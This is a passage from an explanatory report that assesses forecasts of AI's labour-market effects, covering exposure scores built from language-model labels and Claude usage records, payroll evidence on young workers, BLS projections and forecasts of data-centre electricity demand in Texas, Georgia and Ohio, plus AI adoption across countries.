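The ranking looks poor here as well. Frey and Osborne treated creativity as an obstacle to automation, so their classifier rated writers and mathematicians as very safe, yet they are now among the occupations where Copilot is most useful. This evidence is not conclusive, because helping a writer is much easier than replacing one, and a chat assistant's low score for roofers doesn't measure what robots can do. But a forecaster in 2013 who used the classifier to predict which office jobs AI would reach first would have done badly.

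### How researchers score exposure to language models

An *exposure score* is a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Many recent scores follow a method that Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023, which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) describe in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*. A language model reads a description of each task in O*NET and judges whether AI could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It then assigns one of four labels:

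- E0: AI could not halve the time.
- E1: an AI system could do so by itself.
- E2: it could do so only with extra software built around it.
- E3: it could do so only if it can also work with images.

Researchers turn the labels into numbers, typically 1 for a task that AI speeds up directly (E1), 0.5 for one that it speeds up only with additional tools (E2) and 0 for the rest (E0), and average them over the occupation's tasks. A hypothetical job with four equally important tasks, labelled E1, E2, E0 and E0, would score 0.375.

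The score gives no date and doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. If AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, a translation agency might employ half as many translators or sell twice as many pages.

The labels are unstable. Mouchel and colleagues scored 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and over 20% of the labels changed when they changed only the model's temperature, a setting for how random its answers are. When the models could consult news reports and research abstracts, they changed under 1.6% of their labels.

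Consistent labels can still be wrong. Mouchel and colleagues also argue that the usual scores are too high, because they far exceed people's recorded use of the AI model Claude. But the scores measure what AI could do, so one would expect this gap if people are slow to adopt AI for things it can already do.

Occupational exposure scores depend more on which model produces them than on the model's temperature. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

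The models evidently ranked occupations differently, so their disagreement was more than one model scoring every task 3.6 times as high as another. Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate how outcomes had changed in more exposed places and jobs compared with less exposed ones. For individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. The positive estimate is not evidence that AI helped those counties, since the true effect could easily be zero. But a researcher who had used only one of the models wouldn't have known that the result depended on that choice.

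### Scores from records of use

Other researchers count what people use a model for, instead of asking the model what it could do. Their scores depend on who the users are. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

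Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score matters, using survey data on 13.1 million Americans from 2015 to 2024. They estimated the relationship between AI exposure and employment after ChatGPT's release with ten different scores, keeping everything else the same. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower when the score used the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points lower when it used data from 14 months later.

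A separate comparison used two sets of conversations with the same AI models, one from consumers and one from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The estimated effect on employment was negative with the consumer data and positive but statistically insignificant with the business data.

A more basic problem in forecasting which occupations AI will affect is that the list keeps changing. Over those 14 months, 41.8% of occupations moved into a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute most of this movement to changes in who was using Claude, partly because a programming product came out during the period. Some of it may also reflect real changes in what AI can do.

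They also adjusted the scores to match the make-up of the workforce, which shrank the estimated effects by 42% to 93%. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the list. But this adjustment weights occupations by how many people they employ, so a large occupation can rise in the ranking because of its size, even if AI affects each of its workers no more than before.

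### Whether the scores predict anything

Even a shaky exposure score could be useful if it predicted which workers later lost their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested eleven earlier measures of technological exposure, along with education, against American records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. The records list each claimant's last occupation, so they can show job losses that don't appear in employment totals. For example, if a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten others who know the new software, its total employment doesn't change.

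Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, states and months. The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7%, and all the scores together explained 29.1%. When Frank and colleagues added all the scores to a model that already included skills, education, state and date, the share of variation explained rose from 57.9% to 76.2%.

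That is a large improvement, and it held up on data left out of the model's fit. But those data came from the same decade, so the result doesn't show whether the model can forecast later years. Some of the scores also date from 2018 or 2019, near the end of the period they are supposed to predict.

The combined model is also hard to interpret. It associates a higher probability from Frey and Osborne with lower unemployment risk, but a higher one from Arntz and colleagues with higher risk, although both are meant to measure the same thing. Such differences between scores can help a model fit the data even if none of the scores measures exposure to AI well.

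For language models, the simplest comparison shows the opposite of what a forecast of job losses implies. Broady and colleagues found that employment rose by 4% from 2019 to 2024 in the 38 occupations with the highest Copilot scores they could match, and fell by about 1% in the 35 with the lowest. This is weak evidence either way, because most of that period came before anyone had Copilot.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

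Payroll records provide the strongest evidence that exposure scores have some predictive value. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month, up to June 2026, using data from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable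 gap.

The gap came from less hiring rather than more dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with Claude. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs.

An important strength of this test is that Eloundou and colleagues produced the scores in 2023, before most of the outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. But the scores give no reason to expect an effect on 24-year-olds and none on 40-year-olds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at six age groups and found the clear pattern in the youngest, so the finding is more likely to be due to chance than if someone had named that group beforehand.

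The following year provides a partial answer to that worry. The team first published the result in August 2025, when the gap was 15%. The next eleven months of data could have gone either way, and the gap widened to 19%. (The 2025 version gave a figure of 13%, because it adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 15% uses the newer, simpler measure.)

### Rival explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Several other explanations fit at least part of the data.

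Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap between more and less exposed occupations. Rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and could have produced the gap if exposed occupations were more sensitive to them, but adjusting for that sensitivity barely changes it. When the test compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the shortfall is 17.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 17.8 with it.

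Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back on hiring, but leaving out those firms, or all computer occupations, gives similar results.

**Remote work.** Young people may learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may have stopped hiring them for jobs that people can do remotely. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found a decline linked to AI.

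Education is the most serious rival explanation. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, and something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the shortfall, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it drops from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate the effect of AI from other problems affecting graduates.

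Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some later decline was to be expected. Their relative position fell by about 30 points from its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 were lost afterwards.

The gap may also be larger in ADP's records than in the country as a whole. The sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, and only firms that stayed in it throughout. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a shortfall of 13.2% for young workers in the most exposed jobs, while a large government survey shows 2.2%, with an interval from a shortfall of 5.5% to a gain of 1.1%. A forecaster who took the 19% as a national figure could be badly wrong, even if AI caused the gap.

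### Change within occupations

Counts of jobs reveal nothing about how the work itself changes. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, measured this for 371 occupations between 2005 and 2015, using O*NET's surveys of workers. Suppose *A* is the level of some feature of the work in an occupation, such as teamwork, and *W* is that occupation's share of all employment. The national change in the feature has three parts, each summed over all occupations:

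national change = Σ*W*Δ*A* + Σ*A*Δ*W* + Σ Δ*A*Δ*W*

*W* and *A* are the values in 2005, and Δ is the change from 2005 to 2015. The first part comes from changes within occupations, the second from people moving between occupations, and the third from the interaction of the two. For example, the share of people whose work involves a lot of teamwork rose from 74.2% to 79.8%. Of that 5.6-point rise, changes within occupations contributed 5.3 points, movement between occupations 0.7, and the interaction −0.4.

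Change within occupations accounted for the larger part of the change in all 17 job features that Freeman and colleagues examined closely, and in the answers to 222 of the 244 survey questions. The degree of automation in an occupation in 2005 explained less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next ten years.

Most of this decade came before modern AI, and O*NET usually surveys only 20 to 40 workers per occupation. The share of workers who called their jobs highly automated fell from 17.4% to 14.3%, perhaps partly because people stop thinking of familiar software as automation.

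Still, the result is awkward for anyone who forecasts jobs from exposure scores, because researchers calculate the scores from a fixed list of tasks, and the tasks change most. The number of accountants could stay the same until 2035 while their work changes entirely.

### Projections for occupations and industries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Unlike most forecasts of automation, its projections allow for growth in the population and the economy. Frey and Osborne argue that the projections lag behind technology. The bureau's files for 2008 to 2018 contain both projected and actual employment, so anyone can compare the two. But a large error in that decade may not recur, because the bureau may have corrected whatever caused it. The same recession also affected all the occupations, so their results are not independent tests.

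Projections should also be compared with a forecast of no change. Freeman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between an occupation's employment in 2005 and in 2015, because big occupations mostly stay big. Moving fewer than 8% of workers to other occupations would have turned the 2005 distribution of employment into the 2015 one. A correlation of 0.98 between projected and actual employment therefore doesn't show that a projection is better than assuming no change. The useful test is whether it predicts which occupations grow faster than others.

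Some researchers use the bureau's projections to check exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory reported that their score, which combines the Eloundou labels with records of Claude's use, predicts the bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034. This compares one forecast with another, and both could be wrong in the same way, especially if the bureau's economists have read the research on exposure. Yin and Ogut found that 45% of the relationship between the score and the projections disappears when they adjust the score to match the workforce.

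Relying on job titles causes further errors. The bureau points out that some estimates of jobs at risk from driverless lorries count 3 million workers, including drivers who also make sales. The narrower category of heavy truck drivers has 1.7 million, and some of them drive cement mixers and never work the long motorway routes that suit the technology best.

Forecasts for industries usually start from the occupations each industry employs, so they have all these errors too. They also need a forecast of sales, which exposure scores don't provide. If AI lets an industry produce the same output with 20% fewer workers, but lower prices raise sales by 25%, employment doesn't change (0.80 × 1.25 = 1).

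Researchers can compare firms' six-month forecasts of their own AI adoption by industry, but those forecasts don't cover employment, and six months is far too short for planning a training course. To test forecasts of industry employment, researchers would have to record them for each industry now and, in several years, compare their accuracy with that of two baselines, no change and the industry's existing trend.

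## Forecasts for countries, regions and power grids

Electricity demand from data centres, the buildings that house the servers for AI and other online services, is a useful case for comparing forecasts at different scales. Forecasters predict it for the world, for countries and for single power grids, and a meter at each site records actual use. Utilities act on these forecasts by building power stations and lines that their customers pay for over decades.

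### Too high, then too low

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal* that the digital economy could be using half of America's electricity within ten years. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* estimated that American data centres used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2006, and projected that they would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that they were still using only about 70 TWh in 2014.

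The same thing happened worldwide. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%, although the amount of computing had grown more than sixfold. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved their work from half-idle machines to large, well-run data centres.

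By then, forecasters expected data centres' electricity use to remain steady. The 2016 report predicted that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. The 2024 edition estimated that they used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, with the growth due largely to servers with AI chips. A forecast of no change would have been just as inaccurate.

These totals are estimates too, because researchers calculate them from equipment sales and typical power use rather than meter readings. The 2024 edition lowered the 2014 figure from 70 TWh to 58 TWh. From that lower figure, use grew by 31% in four years, compared with the 2016 report's forecast of 4% in six years.

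Today's forecasts still disagree widely. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues) found that reputable national and international forecasts of demand growth from 2025 to 2035 range from 5% to 15% a year. Over ten years, demand would grow to about 1.6 times its starting level at the lowest rate and about 4 times at the highest.

### How connection requests become a forecast

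The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, starts with an ordinary statistical forecast of electricity demand based on weather and the local economy. In this base forecast, demand grows by just over 1% a year (Lamb and Morris, 2025, *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*). ERCOT then adds demand from electric vehicles and existing cryptocurrency mines, and subtracts rooftop solar power.

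It then adds a list of large customers that have asked local utilities for a connection. Some have signed contracts, and for others a utility officer has written a letter attesting that the customer is coming. After a 2023 state law, Texas changed its planning rules so that ERCOT must accept these letters when it plans new power lines.

The list now largely determines the forecast. In the 2024 edition, utilities expected data centres to add 30 gigawatts (GW) of demand by 2030, and in the 2025 edition they expected 78 GW. Part of that increase came from more utilities replying, 17 in 2025 compared with 7 in 2024.

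By spring 2026, large customers had asked to connect 445.8 GW of demand to the Texas grid by 2033, according to ERCOT (2026). That is over five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. Nobody had yet submitted the engineering studies required to connect 321 GW of it, and only 5.9 GW was running.

### Why the requests add up to too much

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, and a developer who waits may lose a place in the queue. Developers therefore have good reason to apply early, ask for more power than their first servers will need, and apply in several places at once.

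Suppose a developer plans one data centre of 300 megawatts (MW) and applies to three utilities. If each utility includes the full request, their forecasts add up to 900 MW. If each counts a third of it, the total is correct, but the utility that supplies the data centre will be 200 MW short and the other two will each have prepared for 100 MW of demand that never comes. Scaling down requests to allow for duplicates can therefore correct a country's forecast while leaving every utility's forecast wrong.

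Most requests from Georgia Power's potential large customers are at an early stage. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that, as of May 2026, these customers could need more than 68 GW in 2032, about four times the utility's historic peak. Over 60 GW of this was still in technical review, with no binding commitment. If every project went ahead, the utility would have to connect more than 11 GW of large customers a year, compared with about 0.1 GW a year before 2021.

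Developers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW, nearly three times the utility's typical peak, before requests became more expensive. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that required developers to prove they could pay, charged them nonrefundable study fees, and penalized them for breaking contracts. They then signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract, and AEP Ohio's forecast of its total demand in 2030 fell by about a third.

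A tariff drives away real projects as well as imaginary ones, so some of the missing requests may reappear in another state. Signed contracts are also an imperfect guide to demand, since a customer can end up using less power than it signed for.

Chip supply provides another check, because it limits how much power AI data centres can use even if developers request the same power several times. For example, if manufacturers could supply 10 million AI chips by 2030 and each needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the chips would need 15 GW. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that utilities may be overstating growth in national data-centre demand by 25 GW by 2030. RMI cites this estimate among analyses that draw on chip supply and AI's computing needs.

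For comparison, utilities expect total peak demand to grow by about 166 GW by then. The 25 GW is itself a forecast, because it depends on how many chips factories will make and how many will go to America. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) also warns that the utilities' growth forecast could be too low. Nobody can tell from chip supply which county will get the data centres.

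Construction sites provide nearer-term evidence. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, cited by RMI, found that work hadn't begun on more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027. Developers in Texas told Rosenberg and colleagues that construction takes one and a half to two and a half years. At that pace, a site started in June 2026 would be ready in December 2027 at the earliest.

### The Texas back-test

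In April 2025, ERCOT executives showed the board how past requests had turned out. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports three results that ERCOT used to adjust two forecasts, one for planning the grid and one for estimating ERCOT's fee income.

| | What happened | Grid-planning forecast | Fee-income forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
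| New large customers due in 2022–24 | About 220 days late on average | 180 days later | 365 days later |
| Data centres due in 2022–24 | Used 49.8% of the power requested | 49.8% of request | 49.8% of request |
| Customers with officer letters, due in 2024 | 55.4% of load in service by February 2025 | 55.4% of request | 20% of request |

The reductions are multiplied together, so the planning forecast counts a 100 MW data centre that has only an officer's letter and is due on 1 January 2027 as 28 MW from the end of June 2027. The fee forecast counts it as about 10 MW from January 2028. ERCOT chose harsher assumptions for the fee forecast because it wanted a cautious estimate of its income. Anyone who quotes "ERCOT's forecast" needs to know which kind of error it was meant to avoid.

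In total, the adjusted planning forecast for 2030 included only 37% of the load requested for that year, according to RMI.

Other Texas data also suggest that data centres use about half of the power they request. ERCOT supplied Rosenberg and colleagues with meter readings from 54 data centres, including cryptocurrency mines. At those that had operated for at least four and a half years, peak use rose for a year or two and then levelled off at 40% to 50% of the authorized connection, so a slow start doesn't fully explain the shortfall. ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for all large customers with permission to connect, whose individual peaks added up to 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved 9,042 MW.

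The officer-letter rate of 55.4% is less certain. ERCOT's *SAWG presentation to WMS* (2025) reports that only 26% of the load in officer letters had appeared. That is close to the 28% from multiplying the two reductions, so the 26% may describe their combined effect.

### Limits of the back-test

ERCOT didn't state how many projects it tested. The number with officer letters must have been fairly small, because the rate covers only one year of due dates, and Lamb and Morris warned the same month that ERCOT had limited data for checking such letters. With so few projects, one large cancellation could change the rate a lot.

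Applying the 55.4% also counts some delays twice, because the forecast separately delays every project by 180 days. ERCOT checked in February 2025 on projects due during 2024, so it would have counted a project due in December and running seven months late as missing. The double counting would make the adjusted forecast too low in later years, when the late projects have arrived.

It may also be too high. Many requests on the 2025 list had start dates from 2027 to 2032, which gives those projects more time to fail than projects due in 2022 to 2024 had. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of these requests included nothing that would identify the project.

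The test also came before the current boom. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that requests rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. A queue growing this fast probably has a different mix of serious and speculative developers. The buildings also differ, since only six of the 54 sites with meter readings were large AI data centres, and these may use their connections more fully than older sites do.

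ERCOT measured past errors and corrected for them, which is not a full hindcast. For that, it would have needed to calculate the rates from earlier projects, such as those due in 2022 and 2023, and then check whether those rates predicted what happened to projects due in 2024.

ERCOT's preliminary 2026 forecast put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, said he thought it too high, according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) proposed two possible corrections to the state's regulator. One used the share of computing projects due by 1 March 2026 that had started. The other used only projects far enough advanced to qualify as firm in "Batch Zero", a new joint study of large connection requests.

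In June the regulator chose Batch Zero, which ERCOT had recommended. ERCOT (2026) records the commissioners' view that it would base planning on "actual numbers". Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of all data centres in the process, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists a delay to the deadline for classifying projects. Stricter entry rules should remove many speculative requests, but nobody knows what share of the approved demand will appear, because no earlier group of projects has been through Batch Zero.

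### The first outcomes

Before ERCOT's adjustments, the utilities' 2025 forecast put peak demand at 94 GW in 2025 and 109 GW in 2026. The 2025 peak stayed below the 2023 record of 85.5 GW, so the forecast was at least 8.5 GW too high within months. Demand reached a new record of 91 GW on 22 July 2026, as Utility Dive reports, but this was still 18 GW below the forecast.

Repeating the 2024 peak of 85.2 GW as the forecast for 2026 would have been about 6 GW too low, a third of the utilities' error. Hot weather pushed up demand in 2026, so in a normal summer the utilities' forecast would probably have missed by more. These two results are evidence against adding up unadjusted requests, but we can't tell from them whether a 50% discount will be right for 2030.

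In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues compared Georgia Power's forecasts with actual peaks in demand. The forecasts made from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Those made from 2017 were closer, but the 2023 forecast again projected a sharp rise. Manickaraj and colleagues note that utilities can recover the cost of new power stations from customers, which gives them a reason to prefer high forecasts. That may explain some of the error, but forecasters who don't build power stations also failed to predict the years of flat demand.

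### Late projects and missing projects

Rosenberg and colleagues made their own forecast for ERCOT by checking individual projects against permits, satellite images and press reports. They then varied mainly the projects' opening dates. The table shows the operating capacity, in GW, of data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
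| Base | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| Late | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The base forecast for 2027 is almost twice the late forecast, but the difference disappears by 2030. A grid operator that sees half the expected demand in 2027 therefore can't tell whether the rest is late or will never arrive. The table leaves out projects that developers hadn't announced by 2025, so the narrow range for 2030 doesn't mean the forecast is precise.

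The choice of quantity matters even more than the dates. Rosenberg and colleagues forecast that Texas data centres will have 48 GW of installed capacity in 2035, but will draw only 14.1 GW on summer weekdays between 4 and 6 pm, when the grid is under most strain. The second figure is lower because sites rarely use their full capacity and don't all peak at the same time. Power stations planned around the wrong figure would supply far too much or far too little electricity.

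### Applying one region's growth to another

For the years after 2027, Rosenberg and colleagues took growth rates from national forecasts and estimated how much of each year's growth would go to Texas. They could fit the Texas estimate to only one year of data, from 2024 to 2025, and that year was extraordinary. The state's share of new capacity had risen in the early 2020s and then levelled off, so a model fitted two years earlier might have produced a very different estimate.

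Manickaraj and colleagues assumed that growth in four south-eastern states would match national or global rates. They ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing its growth rates from 15 published forecasts, and found that utilities expected more growth than the vast majority of the simulations produced. The study compares forecasts only with other forecasts, and its result depends on the starting level.

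The simulations start from 4.3 GW of data centres in 2025, while utility filings suggest 5.1 to 6.7 GW. The study estimates that the utilities expect to add 8.7 GW by 2030. Adding that much to 4.3 GW requires growth of about 25% a year, which only one of the 15 forecasts reaches. Adding it to 6.7 GW requires about 18% a year, which three forecasts reach and two more almost reach. The utilities' forecast is still higher than most, but it looks much less extreme.

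### American task lists in other countries

Researchers often forecast AI's effects on jobs outside the United States by applying exposure scores to a country's mix of occupations. But most of these scores come from O*NET's descriptions of American jobs.

An American bookkeeper might have four equally important tasks, three of which AI could do in half the time, for a score of 0.75. A bookkeeper in another country might spend half the day on the same four tasks and the other half collecting paper receipts and queuing at the tax office. The second bookkeeper's score should be about 0.38, but the usual method assigns 0.75 because the job title is the same.

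Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*, used surveys of workers in many countries and found that people in the same occupation tend to do more routine work in poorer countries. A forecast that ignores this difference will err in a direction that depends on the technology. Older software may take over routine work more easily, but language models can't help much with routine work done on paper.

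Workers also need a computer and an internet connection to use generative AI. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) estimated that poor digital access prevented nearly half of the Latin American jobs that could benefit from generative AI from doing so. Exposure scores don't include this limit, so they can overstate the effect where few people can use the tools.

Because every country's forecast uses the same scores, the forecasts also share errors that won't cancel in a total.

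### What AI use by country shows

Records of AI use don't depend on the American task list, but they are incomplete. Anthropic's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* (2025) compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Income per person was a strong predictor of use, and a country with 1% higher income had about 0.7% more use per person. On that relationship, a country with twice the income per person of another would have about 60% more use per person. These figures cover only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so they don't measure a country's total use of AI.

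*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, covers countries whose main languages supply little text for training models. The share of people using AI there was about 20% lower than income and other conditions would predict. A forecast based on income alone would be too high for these countries now, but could become too low if models improve quickly in their languages.

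The mix of industries affects both how many people use AI and what they use it for. Eurostat's survey for 2024 found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, but almost half of those in information and communication did. In India, more than half of Claude use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide. A forecast for India based on how use spread across occupations in America would probably be too high for offices and too low for software firms.

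These are comparisons between countries at one moment, so they don't show that a country's use will rise by 0.7% when its income rises by 1%, or that a poorer country will follow the American path a few years later.

No published study appears to have tested forecasts of AI adoption for a range of countries against what happened. The closest test is the record of American firms' six-month expectations, which covers one country and a very short lead time. A proper test would record forecasts for many countries now, using the same survey question in each, and score them after two or three years. The forecasts should be compared with a baseline in which every country keeps its present rank and its AI adoption grows at the average pace, because even a forecaster who knew nothing about local conditions could predict that rich countries will still use more AI than poor ones.
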